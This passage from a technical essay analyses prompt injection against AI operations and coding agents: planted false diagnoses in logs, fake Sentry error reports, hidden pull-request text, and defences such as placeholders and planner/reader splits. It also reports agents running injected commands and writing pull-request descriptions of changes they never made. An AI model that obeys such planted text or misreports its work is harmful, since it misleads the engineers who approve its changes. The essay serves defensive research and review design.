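Anyone may read the public bug report, but an agent that follows instructions in it lets an outsider direct its actions. The company can rely on the signing key because no outsider can change it, but the key must stay secret because anyone with a copy could sign a fake release.

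A high integrity label means only that outsiders could not have written or altered the data, which can still be wrong. At Kiro, Somarouthu recounts, one outdated line in a reference document spread into several tickets before a person noticed. Most bug reports are honest, even though outsiders can write them. The label still matters because an attacker chooses the wording most likely to make an attack succeed, while honest mistakes are random.

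When an agent combines data, the result deserves only as much trust as its least trusted input, which mirrors the rule for confidentiality. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical model of AI agents, makes the idea exact: changing untrusted data must not influence any value that counts as trusted. Leaving randomness aside, suppose a decision f depends on trusted data t and untrusted data u. The decision is trusted only if

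f(t, u) = f(t, u′) for every possible u and u′.

Outsiders who write bug reports can influence a diagnosis based on them, because different reports should lead to different diagnoses. Other decisions, such as which commands the agent may run, don't have to depend on what outsiders write. A company therefore has to choose which decisions outsiders must not influence.

### Why error logs contain strangers' text

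*Prompt injection* means placing text in an agent's inputs to make the agent do what the text's author wants. The author can type it to the model directly or leave it in a web page, file or log that the agent will read later. Prompt injection can work because a language model receives its instructions and its evidence as one sequence of text. Training teaches the model to treat them differently but doesn't guarantee that it will.

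Error logs contain text from outsiders by design. Programs record the usernames from failed logins so that engineers can investigate, and anyone can type anything into a username box. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) lists other fields that outsiders choose and companies store, including web addresses, email headers and the text a browser uses to identify itself. Outsiders often don't need an account to fill these fields, because systems record failed requests too.

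*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends assuming that attackers wrote part of the telemetry. Changing what users sent before logging it would make the logs less useful for finding faults, so more careful logging would not solve the problem.

Security engineers have long dealt with *log injection*, in which an attacker forges or hides entries by breaking the log's format. Format checks can stop that but not prompt injection, because a well-formed log line can still contain a misleading sentence in one of its fields.

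### Planted explanations

In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested whether an outsider could steer a root-cause agent through telemetry alone. (AIOps means AI for IT operations.) Their test applications were a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking service. The simulated attacker could use only the public parts of each application and knew nothing about the agent.

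The attack caused errors and planted a false explanation and a matching fix in their records. The fix would have left the system insecure by adding an untrusted software source, rolling a program back to a version with known flaws, or weakening a security setting. The same errors could set off the alert that started the agent.

The researchers tested two agent designs, ReAct and Flash, which adds supervision of the agent's workflow and lets the agent use past failures. They ran each design on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, with three applications and three harmful repairs. They tried each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials in total. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's. They used another model, o4-mini, to judge this and found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

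About 90% of the attacks succeeded. The rate was 97% on the social network, 92% on the shop and 82% on the hotel service, where web-address encoding garbled the planted text. At 60 trials per application, these rates imply 162 successes in 180 trials, with 11 failures on the hotel service. The paper's breakdown of failures lists 13 for the hotel service, which would lower its success rate to 78% and the overall rate to 88.9%. The 13 is probably an error, because the rates for the two models, 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1, also imply 162 successes. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

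Pasquini and colleagues tried ten ordinary injection phrases, which tell a model to abandon its instructions or play a role, on the combination that had been easiest to attack. None of them ever worked. The agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of the runs and ignored it in most of the others.

The difference probably arises because a planted explanation acts as evidence rather than as an order. The agent has to find a cause and a repair, and the text supplies both. It contains no command, so a model trained to refuse strangers' commands has nothing to refuse. Software that scans for injected text has the same difficulty. Detectors from Microsoft and Meta missed every planted explanation, and a research detector called DataSentinel caught only 15%.

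This attack deliberately exploits a habit that Clark and colleagues saw in SREGym, where agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the answer. The applications in the experiment had no defect, and the correct diagnosis was that someone was sending bad requests. The attack may be harder during a real outage, when the false explanation would have to compete with evidence of a real defect. Even without an alert, 11 of 15 attacks succeeded against the most resistant agent when it inspected the applications on a schedule.

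The agents also made the false explanations more convincing, often by adding true details that the attacker hadn't supplied, such as the exact version of the web server. An engineer who saw correct internal details next to a false cause in the diagnosis might reasonably assume that the agent had checked both.

### Sentry and Azure DevOps

In June 2026, Tenet Security, which specialises in securing AI agents, reported a similar weakness in Sentry, a product many developers use to collect error reports from running applications. A web page must be able to report errors from any visitor's browser, so the key for submitting reports is public. Outsiders can use it to submit false reports, and when a developer asks a coding agent to fix open errors, the agent can't tell the false reports from real ones.

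*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Tenet's attack succeeded 85% of the time across popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Tenet confirmed the attack against more than 100 real targets and found 2,388 organisations with exposed keys. The agents ran Tenet's code with the developer's full permissions, even when instructed to ignore untrusted data.

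It is unclear how these figures fit together. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* attributes the 85% to controlled tests. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, assistants at more than 100 companies ran the test code, so the 100 may be successes rather than attempts. The 2,388 organisations had keys that would accept a false report, but some may have no agent that reads the reports. The figures are good evidence that the attack works on real products, but they don't reliably show how many companies an attacker could harm.

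Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on June 3. The Next Web reports that Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the cause, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one piece of text. Sentry has a point, because it can't verify every visitor's browser, and Pasquini and colleagues' results suggest that filters for known wording are easy to evade. However, the planted text reached the agent looking just like Sentry's own advice. Sentry could send its advice in a separate field that outsiders can't write to. An outsider could still submit a false explanation, but it would no longer seem to come from Sentry.

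On July 21, Manifold Security reported a related weakness in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's product for managing code, pull requests and bug reports (*Invisible Ink*, 2026). According to *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026), hidden text could make a coding agent use a developer's permissions to reach sensitive data, a problem known as a confused deputy. The finding came from a demonstration, not from an attack on a company.

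The text was in the description of a pull request, where a person using a browser couldn't see it. Having a person check an agent's inputs is of little use if that person sees different text from what the model receives. Software could remove hidden text before the agent reads a page, or show it to the reviewer.

Bug reports can carry hidden instructions too. Defra's *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from the UK's environment department, lists this as a risk when an agent connects to Azure DevOps. The MCP server lets administrators limit an agent to certain areas, such as repositories or bug reports, so an agent that only needs code doesn't have to read bug reports written by outsiders.

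### How 2026 models fare

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models in April on cloud logs and other operational records that contained planted commands. Each model received each of the 32 planted texts five times. Software intercepted the commands, so none ran. One version of the instructions allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems, and another limited it to reporting its findings.

| Model | Tried the planted command | Tried any dangerous command | Tried the planted command when told only to report |
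|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Sonnet 4.6 never tried the planted command, but it tried a dangerous command of its own in almost a fifth of the trials with planted text. It did this in none of the 50 trials with harmless records, so the planted text seems to have influenced it. It had detected the attack in 72% of the trials with planted text, so detecting an attack is a different ability from resisting it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed the obviously malicious part of a command and tried to run the rest. Shah identified dangerous commands using simple text patterns that nobody had validated,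 so the middle column is less reliable than the others.

Some models act on operational text even when no attacker is involved. Llama 3.3 tried dangerous commands in 44% of the trials with harmless records, some of which described repairs that someone had already completed. An agent that repeats an old repair because it appears in a log can cause an outage.

Filters from Microsoft and Google and an open-source filter also did badly, each catching at most one of the 32 texts. They caught the texts they had missed when Shah removed the surrounding log format, which suggests that timestamps and service names made the commands look routine.

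Sonnet 4.6's zero in Shah's test and Tenet's success against Claude Code two months later may differ because the tests did. Shah used a fixed set of texts, while Tenet imitated the advice of a particular product. A good result on a fixed set is weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker who keeps rewriting the text until it works.

All eight models are older than those with perfect scores on SREGym-Lite. The newer models probably resist better, as GPT-4.1 resisted better than GPT-4o. But a high diagnosis score doesn't establish that, because SREGym's noise consists of random disturbances that aren't designed to mislead the agent.

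Telling the agent only to report almost eliminated the planted commands, except with Llama. This instruction is easy to add, but the test counted only commands, not false conclusions. A misled agent can still write a bad diagnosis that a person or another agent acts on. *Poisoning the Watchtower* found models substantially more vulnerable when summarising security logs than when classifying events or choosing a remedy. The written diagnosis may therefore be the weakest point in a chain like AWS's, where one agent writes the plan and another edits the code.

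### Replacing outsiders' text with placeholders

Pasquini and colleagues also built AIOpsShield, a defence that removes outsiders' text before the agent sees it. The defence needs some preparation before the agent starts work.

First, software enters a harmless, unique marker into every public input it can find and searches the telemetry for it. Outsiders can write to any field where the marker appears. Engineers can add inputs that the software missed, since they know the application and have its code.

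Next, a language model writes a template for each kind of record that contained the marker. The template separates the fixed wording from the variable fields, such as the time, error type and username, and labels a field untrusted if the marker appeared in it. The software tests each template on several versions of the record containing random characters and returns it to the model if it fails. The social network needed 84 templates, the shop 132 and the hotel service 12. An attacker can't influence this stage, because the records contain no text from real users.

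Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield compares each record with the templates and replaces the untrusted fields with placeholders, such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same placeholder, so the agent can still see, for example, that one user caused 300 errors. The original records stay in storage for engineers to inspect. The method resembles the placeholders that protect personal data, but it selects fields by who can write them, not by how sensitive they are.

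When the researchers repeated their attacks with this defence in place, none succeeded. They also tested whether the defence made the agent worse at 12 ordinary tasks with no attack. The agent tried each task three times with the defence and three times without it. It succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the defence and 18 of 36 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

However, the test favoured the defence, because its 12 tasks involved only two kinds of fault, an unregistered database user and a wrong port number, and neither depends on what a customer typed. Placeholders hinder diagnosis much more when the customer's text triggers the fault, as with the web form that fails on addresses containing "ł". As a partial remedy, ordinary software could pass on a few fixed properties of the hidden text, such as its length and whether it contains accented letters, which are too limited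 to hold a false explanation written by an attacker.

AIOpsShield also depends on engineers being able to list the application's log messages in advance. Every release may add new messages, so the company has to repeat the preparation or let some text from outsiders reach the agent. It could also withhold any record that matches no template, but then the agent would miss the newest messages, which are often the most useful after a bad release.

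The defence can't hide outsiders' actions from the agent. Someone who sends thousands of bad requests just after a release can make the release look faulty without writing any text the agent will read. The agent might then recommend an unnecessary rollback. This is less serious than installing an attacker's software, but it can still disrupt a service.

*Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) proposes that programs write only values of fixed types, such as numbers and error codes, to the main log and store free text separately. An agent can do much of its work without opening the text. If it does open the text, the software marks it as untrusted, but the paper acknowledges that this only reduces the risk.

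### Bug reports and separate planners

Placeholders don't work for bug reports, because the agent needs the text they would replace. A log line has a few fields from outsiders in known positions, but a bug report is entirely free prose. If software replaced the description with "Report#12", the agent would have nothing to investigate. Yet Sherlock, Cognition's Auto-Triage and RV Tech's agent all start from reports that people have written.

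CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) lets a model read untrusted text but keeps that text from choosing the agent's actions. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models. One model, the planner, sees only the trusted request and writes a short program for the task. The other, the reader, extracts information from the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the planner's program, calls the tools and stores the reader's answers, tagging each value with its source and who may read it.

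Take again the customers who can't log in after changing their email address. An engineer has asked the agent to handle new reports, and the planner writes a program without seeing any of them:

- ask the reader which feature the report concerns, from a fixed list
- fetch that feature's recent errors and releases
- if the errors began after a release, draft a rollback for review
- otherwise, open a ticket for the team responsible.

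A command planted in a report may fool the reader, but the most harm the reader can do is name the wrong feature. The tags add protection because a policy can use them to forbid the agent to install software from a source whose name came from untrusted text. Such a policy would have blocked one of the three harmful repairs in Pasquini and colleagues' experiments.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a design in which only calls planned without knowledge of the untrusted data can run, as long as the component that reads that data has no control over the order of steps. The paper also reports that the design can't handle tasks in which the data determines the necessary steps, and that an attacker can still distort the component's answers.

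That restriction is a serious drawback for root-cause analysis, because a plan written in advance is close to the scripts that companies already had. Pasquini and colleagues also doubt that defences based on fixed policies suit open-ended investigations. CaMeL may suit familiar incidents better. Some of the Kiro agent's playbooks could probably become fixed plans, but an unfamiliar failure would still need a less restricted agent or a person.

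*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents and proves that they keep to the planned steps. It also acknowledges *branch steering*, in which untrusted data affects which planned branch the program takes. In the login example, a false report could lead to a drafted rollback instead of a ticket. Designers therefore have to make every branch acceptable even if an outsider chooses it. The paper lists gaps inherited from CaMeL's software, which can leave a value labelled as trusted when it depends on an untrusted condition.

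Microsoft's FIDES, which also isolates untrusted text, completed about half as many of the simulated Slack tasks as an ordinary agent without checks. The drop could be quite different for a current model investigating an outage.

| Defence | What an outsider can still do | What the agent loses |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to ignore commands in data | Plant a false explanation, or a command that works on some models | Very little |
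| A filter for injected text | Use wording that looks like routine operations | Very little |
| Placeholders | Distort counts and timing, or use a field that the preparation missed | Faults that depend on what a customer typed |
| A separate planner and reader | Distort the reader's answers and so steer between planned branches | Any step that nobody planned |

A company can also let the agent investigate freely with read-only access and treat its diagnosis as untrusted. Someone or something then has to raise the diagnosis's integrity label before it can lead to a change. This step is called *endorsement*, the counterpart of declassification. A reasonable rule is that the agent may take a hypothesis from a bug report, but the evidence for it has to come from a source outsiders can't write to, such as the repository's history, the deployment records or a test.

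For the login fault, the agent could create a fake account in a test system, change its email address and try to log in. If the login fails, the company no longer has to trust the customer's report. But the check has to test the claimed cause. Pasquini and colleagues' agents looked up the web server's version and found that it was consistent with the false explanation, but this didn't establish that the version caused the errors. Trying the proposed upgrade on an isolated copy might have exposed the mistake. The copy would need to have no access to anything valuable, because the upgrade itself could be malicious.

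### Stored lessons

A planted explanation does more damage if the agent saves it to memory, because it can then affect all later investigations, including those where the logs contain no text from outsiders.

The Kiro team stores each correction from an engineer once and gives it to every future session. Somarouthu reports that the software that captured these corrections accepted whatever text was pending when a session ended, so interrupted sessions passed raw ticket comments on to later ones. This was an accident, and Somarouthu mentions no attack, but it gave ticket text the authority of an engineer's correction, which is what an attacker would want.

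The team now checks that each lesson has the required structure before storing it, and a nightly job removes bad entries. The structure check should catch a raw comment, but a false lesson can still pass. Recording where each lesson came from and keeping its integrity label would be safer. A lesson based on a public bug report would then remain an untrusted suggestion until an engineer confirmed it, however often the agent retrieved it.

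This is more work than checking the format, and reviewing hundreds of lessons could take up much of the time the agent saves. The company can limit the work by reviewing only lessons that would change what the agent does, such as those that recommend a particular repair. The Kiro team already does something similar for playbooks. The agent drafts a new one after an unfamiliar incident, and engineers review it.

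AIOpsShield's placeholders can't clean up a memory that is already corrupted, because its templates cover telemetry, while a stored lesson is text the agent wrote itself. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that their defence doesn't protect against an attacker who can poison the agent's other inputs. A company that discovers an outsider misled an investigation therefore also has to find and delete the lessons the agent saved from that investigation, and any playbook built on them.

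## Approval: what makes an agent's code change authorised

An agent that can write to one branch can open a pull request without breaking any access rule, but somebody still has to decide whether the change may go live. Three activities contribute to that decision, and people often treat them as one.

- *Testing*: software runs the code to see whether it behaves as expected.
- *Review*: someone examines the change and judges whether it is right.
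- *Approval*: someone with the authority to permit the change does so.

Approving a change is separate from reviewing it, since an engineer can approve a change without reading it. SLSA's *Source*, part of a security standard for producing software, formally distinguishes the two, stating that people with limited access to a project may be able to review changes but may not approve them. Passing tests count as permission only if the repository is set up to merge whatever passes, in which case whoever set it up gave permission in advance.

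An agent's change is therefore authorised when someone entitled to permit it has approved it, either individually or through a rule that covers it. Authorisation doesn't make the change correct, since the label printer's null check could also get a valid approval.

### Separation of duties when an agent writes the code

*Separation of duties* is the rule that whoever makes a change may not be the only one to approve it. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, applies it to code by recommending that repositories stop people from approving their own pull requests. The rule is meant to stop one person from changing a running system alone, whether by mistake or with bad intent.

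When an agent writes the code, it is less obvious who made the change. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a login fault, the agent opens a pull request under its own name, and the engineer approves it. The record shows two names, but the engineer is the only person involved. The engineer also chose the task, may have suggested the cause, and wants to close the ticket.

The code-hosting platforms GitHub and GitLab use different methods to stop people from approving changes they asked an agent to write. GitHub keeps the agent as the author but doesn't count the approval of the person who asked for the work. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that if a repository requires approvals, another reviewer has to approve what Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, has written. GitLab names the person who started the agent as the author. According to GitLab's *Composite identity*, this is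 for compliance frameworks such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which typically forbid the same user from both writing a change and approving it for production. A guide for GitLab's developers, also titled *Composite Identity*, explains that if the agent's account were the author, the person who started the agent could approve the change and bypass the check on self-approval.

Both methods assume that a person started the agent. When an alarm starts it, there is nobody to exclude, and a single approval means only one person has been involved. SLSA's *Source integrity threats*, an older draft, was stricter. It required two trusted people for every change and counted the proposer as one of them only if the proposer was trusted. Under that rule, two engineers would have to approve a change proposed by an alarm-started agent.

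The platforms also can't easily detect when a reviewer has become a co-author. A reviewer can tell Copilot in a comment what to change, or add code to the branch directly. Somebody who has steered an agent through five revisions has much the same stake in the result as the engineer who started it. At LaunchDarkly, the agents' pull requests appear under one employee's name, so that employee can't approve any of them, and the check could exclude someone who had nothing to do with the change.

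### When a second agent approves

GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on September 1 that Copilot's approval, and not just its comments as before, can count towards the number of approvals a repository requires. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and new commits cancel Copilot's approval as they would a person's. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests from bots, including its own coding agent. GitHub describes limits on which files Copilot may approve, but none based on who wrote the change.

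Agents already review many code changes written by agents. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found that 248,641 of 2.83 million pull requests by agents, or 8.8%, had at least one review by an AI product. In 208,145 of these, the product that wrote the code also reviewed it. Of the four products that reviewed both their own changes and those of other products, three left 58% to 65% more comments, on average, on their own. This is weak evidence against the suspicion that products review their own code more leniently. But the data don't show whether a person also reviewed the change, or whether the author and reviewer had the same blind spots, since different products may run the same model and a single product may run several.

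Separation of duties works between people because two people seldom make the same mistake for the same reason, but platforms enforce it between accounts. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests*, a user complains that one automation can't approve what another has written because both use the same GitHub account. The suggested remedy is to give them separate identities, which meets GitHub's requirement but doesn't make the second judgement any more independent. The SLSA draft warned about people who approve their own changes through a second account and proposed mapping every account to a real person, but no such mapping exists for two agents.

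A more useful test is whether one mistake, or one piece of planted text, could fool both agents. Copilot has a weakness here because it reads its review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed change. GitHub says this lets developers try out new instructions before merging them, but it also means that an agent that writes a change could rewrite the instructions for reviewing it. SLSA lets an organisation authorise a "trusted robot" for defined tasks only if nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or code, and a reviewer that takes instructions from the change's author hardly meets that condition. Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* describes a safer design, in which Cursor's agent applies the old approval policy to any pull request that edits the policy, or requires a human review if it can't find the old version. Administrators who let Copilot approve changes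 should at least exclude the instruction files from what it may approve.

Running tests on an agent's change needs permission, as merging does, because the platform has to execute the agent's code, sometimes with access to passwords and tokens. GitHub therefore requires a person to approve this step by default. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that administrators have been able to waive this requirement since March, because waiting for approval delays the test results. Before waiving it, a company should make sure that the test machines hold no sensitive credentials.

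### Whether a person looks

Companies often say that an agent's changes are safe because a person reviews them. This assumes that the reviewer looks at the change, has the evidence to judge it, can detect an error in it, and is free to refuse it. If any of these assumptions is false, a bad change can get through.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) tested the first premise in May on 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in popular public repositories.

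| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
| By agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| By people and agents | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| By people only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

For 84% of the pull requests, then, the record shows no human participation. (The paper's text gives the mixed reviews as 40.34% of all reviewed pull requests, but 4,034 out of 12,975 is 31.09%, which is the figure in the paper's own table. The wrong percentage looks like the count with a decimal point in it, and the 84% doesn't depend on it.)

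The figure cannot show whether anyone read a change because, as Duma and colleagues point out, a maintainer who reads it carefully and merges it without a comment leaves the same record as one who never opened it. In repositories that had pull requests from both agents and humans, people took a recorded part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the humans'. The kind of participation differed. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as "fix this test", compared with under 2% on people's changes.

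Review has probably become more common since those data were collected. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which covers only merged changes, found that more than half of agents' changes had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, the usual rate for changes by people. However, the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine the change in 40.1% of agents' pull requests. The comparable figure for human pull requests was 21.5%.

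Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer is counted as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer is counted as the author. Separation of duties is a reason to count the developer as the author, which makes the situation considerably worse than the 14% suggests.

### What the reviewer can see

Reviewers usually start with the description of a change, which the agent also wrote. Gong, Pinna and colleagues compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests by agents (*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, 2026). They found serious mismatches in 406 of the pull requests (1.7%), and in 2.1% of bug fixes. In a hand-sorted set that also included milder mismatches, the most common problem was a description of changes that the agent had not made (45%).

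The 1.7% comes from a rough automatic score. In a sample that people checked, about a quarter of its alarms were false, and it missed almost half of the serious mismatches. If those rates held for the whole set, the true share would be about 2.4%. Reviewers accepted only 28% of the mismatched pull requests, against 80% of the others, so they seem to notice many of these cases, probably in part because anyone can find this kind of error by comparing the description with the code.

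A root-cause fix also depends on the claim that this code caused the failure. A reviewer can't confirm that by reading the changed lines, and needs the evidence behind the diagnosis. If the agent links each claim to a query, as Kiro's does, the reviewer can run the query again, but may not have permission to. In the login example, most employees who can read the change can't read the original log line that prompted it. At least one approver has to be able to see both the change and the evidence, or the approval won't cover the reason for the change.

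### Errors that look right

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners from 31 countries about how they review code by people and by agents. Of these, 64.9% initially trusted agents' changes less, and 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving them. For a person's change, the most common sufficient reason to approve was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41%). For an agent's change, only 24% chose this, while 55% said they had to reason through the critical cases themselves.

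That is sensible, since the agent may have written the tests too, but it is hard to do. Of the 158 respondents who explained why agents' changes are harder to approve, 41% mentioned missing project context and 29% mentioned code that looks right but isn't. Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept small revisions to code. Telling them that an AI had written a revision made no clear difference, but they accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was complex.

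Agarwal and colleagues found similar worries among 3,100 blog posts and forum threads about code review, which they sorted with the help of language models. One practitioner writes that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard", and another says that reviewers with too many changes skim instead of reading. The researchers used such accounts to build a causal model in which a higher load and tidier code both make reviews shallower. They present the model as hypotheses to test. The accounts are developers' opinions about why reviews fail and don't measure how often reviews fail.

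A wrong diagnosis is harder for a reviewer to detect than a bug, because code like the label printer's null check contains no mistakes. Reasoning through the critical cases helps only if the reviewer thinks of the customer whose address went missing.

### Freedom to refuse

Reviewers say they are stricter with agents' changes than with people's. Rahman and colleagues asked reviewers what they would do if part of a change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in time. For an agent's change, 43.9% said they would block it, compared with 19.4% for a person's. 5.5% said they would approve an agent's change and note the doubt, compared with 19.8% for a person's.

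Their behaviour looks different in *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), which follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agents' code. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of people's changes in the same repositories fell over the same period. The paper attributes the shift to habit and a growing workload, and rules out a drop in the size of changes as the explanation. Experienced reviewers may also have learned to give agents the tasks that agents do well, in which case some of the extra approvals were deserved. Agarwal and colleagues report a fall in unreviewed changes, which is compatible with this finding because more changes can get a review while each review becomes shallower, although they present the two results as conflicting.

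Refusing also takes more work than approving, because a reviewer who wants to reject a diagnosis may have to redo the investigation to say what is wrong with it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), based on the same survey, Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the reasons, checks and ownership that a generated change lacks and the reviewer has to supply. The practitioners in the survey were willing to review agents' changes that came with a clear scope, real validation and a named person who would look after the code. A company can require all three before a change enters the review queue, so that whoever started the agent does the missing work.

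An outage also puts pressure on the reviewer to approve a fix. Refusing one while customers can't log in prolongs the harm, and the reviewer has to justify the delay, possibly in the middle of the night. Separating the mitigation from the repair helps. If somebody first rolls back the release or switches off the broken feature, the reviewer can reject the permanent fix without keeping the service down.

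### What to check in a root-cause fix

Suppose an agent reports that a web form loses every address containing "ł" because a rule added last week accepts only unaccented letters. The agent's pull request changes one line of that rule. The line is easy to read, but the reviewer has four other things to check.

The reviewer should test the causal claim by looking for cases that don't fit it. If the new rule is the cause, addresses with "ł" should have gone missing and plain ones should not, and the losses should have started when the rule went live. A dozen lost addresses without unusual letters would mean there is another fault, and losses from a month ago would mean the new rule didn't cause all of them.

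Somebody should reproduce the same failure by entering an invented address, such as "ul. Długa 4", in the old version of the form and watching it disappear. An error message would be a different failure, because customers who saw one would have corrected the address or complained.

**The fix needs a test that fails without it and passes with it.** The reviewer, or preferably the build server, should run the same test on the old code and the fixed code. On the old code, it should fail because the address is missing, not because the test uses a function that exists only in the new code. For this fault, the test has to follow the address from the form to the stored order, since a test of the rule alone would pass even if a later step also dropped the letter.

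The reviewer should know who can roll the change back, how long that takes and what the rollback leaves behind. Restoring the old line is easy, but it doesn't remove the data that the new line accepted. If the program that prints the labels can't handle "ł", orders saved with that letter since the fix will still crash it after the rollback.

Some failures, such as intermittent disk errors, can't be reproduced on demand. For these, the company can release the fix to a few servers and compare their error rate with that of the rest, much as Elastic compared two versions of its checkout service. Until those results are in, the pull request should describe the cause as unconfirmed, so that later readers don't assume it was established.

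All this takes longer than reading the code. Practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues said they spend a larger share of their time running the code when an agent wrote it, but running the code still ranked only fifth out of eight review activities. For a root-cause fix, it should rank near the top unless the build server has already run the code.

### When review is worth its cost

A company can't check every change this thoroughly. A simple rule helps to decide which ones deserve it. Review pays when

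chance of error × chance that the reviewer catches it × loss if the error goes live > cost of the review.

In a hypothetical case, 8% of an agent's changes are wrong, reviewers catch half of the wrong ones, and each review costs $150 of an engineer's time. Review then pays for itself if the loss from a wrong change is more than $3,750, since 0.08 × 0.5 × $3,750 = $150.

The catch rate of one half is the product of four rates, one for each premise, and none of them seems alarming by itself. If a person really looks at 90% of changes, has the evidence in 80% of those cases, can detect the error in 75% of the cases that remain and feels free to refuse in 95% of them, the overall rate is 51%.

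Now suppose that tired reviewers catch only 10% of the errors. The threshold rises to $18,750, so reviewing a change that could do $10,000 of damage costs more than it saves. Review now prevents only $80 of the average $800 loss from merging such a change unread. That loss is as large as before, so instead of merging these changes unread, the company should find a better check, reduce the possible damage or reject them.

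The cost of review includes the harm that continues while a fix waits. If the fault costs $500 an hour and the pull request waits four hours, the total cost is $2,150 and the threshold rises to $53,750. A rollback that stops the harm brings the threshold back to $3,750. Reviewers also reject some good fixes, which adds to the cost in the same way.

The average loss from a wrong change can mislead, because a few errors cause most of the damage. If 99 wrong changes in 100 cost $500 each and the last costs $1 million, the average loss is $10,495, and review pays even though nearly every error it catches costs only $500. But using the average this way assumes that reviewers catch the expensive error as often as the others. If the expensive errors are subtle faults in complex code, as the experiment with 385 developers would suggest, the rule overstates what review is worth.

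Agarwal and colleagues list benefits of code review that the rule omits. People learn a codebase by reviewing it, and a team that stops reviewing may be unable to repair the code when the agent can't.

### Merging without a human

Supporters of unattended merging argue that companies waste reviewers' scarce attention. They say agents can write more code than people can read, so people who try to review all of it review it badly. cubic, which sells an AI reviewer, argues in its documentation that low-risk changes can go ahead once its reviewer has found no problems, and that people can spend their time on security, infrastructure and product logic. The practitioners in Agarwal and colleagues' collection also report that reviewing only the risky changes speeds up work and that requiring a review for every change slows it down.

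The rule partly supports this argument. An agent's review is nearly always worth having because it costs very little. If it removes 60% of the errors first, the share of wrong changes falls from 8% to 3.2%, and the threshold for a human review rises from $3,750 to $9,375. More changes then fall below the threshold, this time because the risk has actually fallen.

Sources disagree about how many errors an agent's review removes. One text in the same collection reports that CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer, found about 82% of planted bugs. Others say such tools flag style issues and miss faults that appear only under heavy load, which are often the ones that cause outages. The 60% figure would also be too high if the two agents shared blind spots.

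The strongest objection to the rule is that it treats errors as accidents that occur at a steady rate, when an attacker can cause them deliberately, as Pasquini and colleagues did with planted explanations. If the pull request repeats such an explanation, a reviewing agent may accept it too, and without a human reviewer, everyone who checks the change could be misled by the same text. A person should therefore review any fix whose evidence includes text from outsiders, however small the fix is.

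The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk. Documentation and small configuration edits are among cubic's examples of low-risk changes, but configuration faults caused both the hotel-booking retry storm and the outage that blocked file attachments. Documentation can now cause harm too, because agents act on it, as the Kiro team found.

It makes more sense to sort changes by how much damage they could do and how quickly someone could undo it. The tiers for a root-cause agent might look like this.

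| If the change is wrong | Example | Who permits it |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm, easy to undo | Clearer wording on an internal error page | A standing rule, after tests and an agent's review |
| Some harm, but the old version can return within minutes | The repair to the web form | One engineer who neither started nor steered the agent |
| Great harm, or harm that nobody can undo | Changes to login, payments, permissions or stored data | Two people, one of them responsible for the system |
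| Later mistakes become harder to stop | Changes to approval policies, review instructions, existing tests or alarms | Two people, whatever the size of the change |

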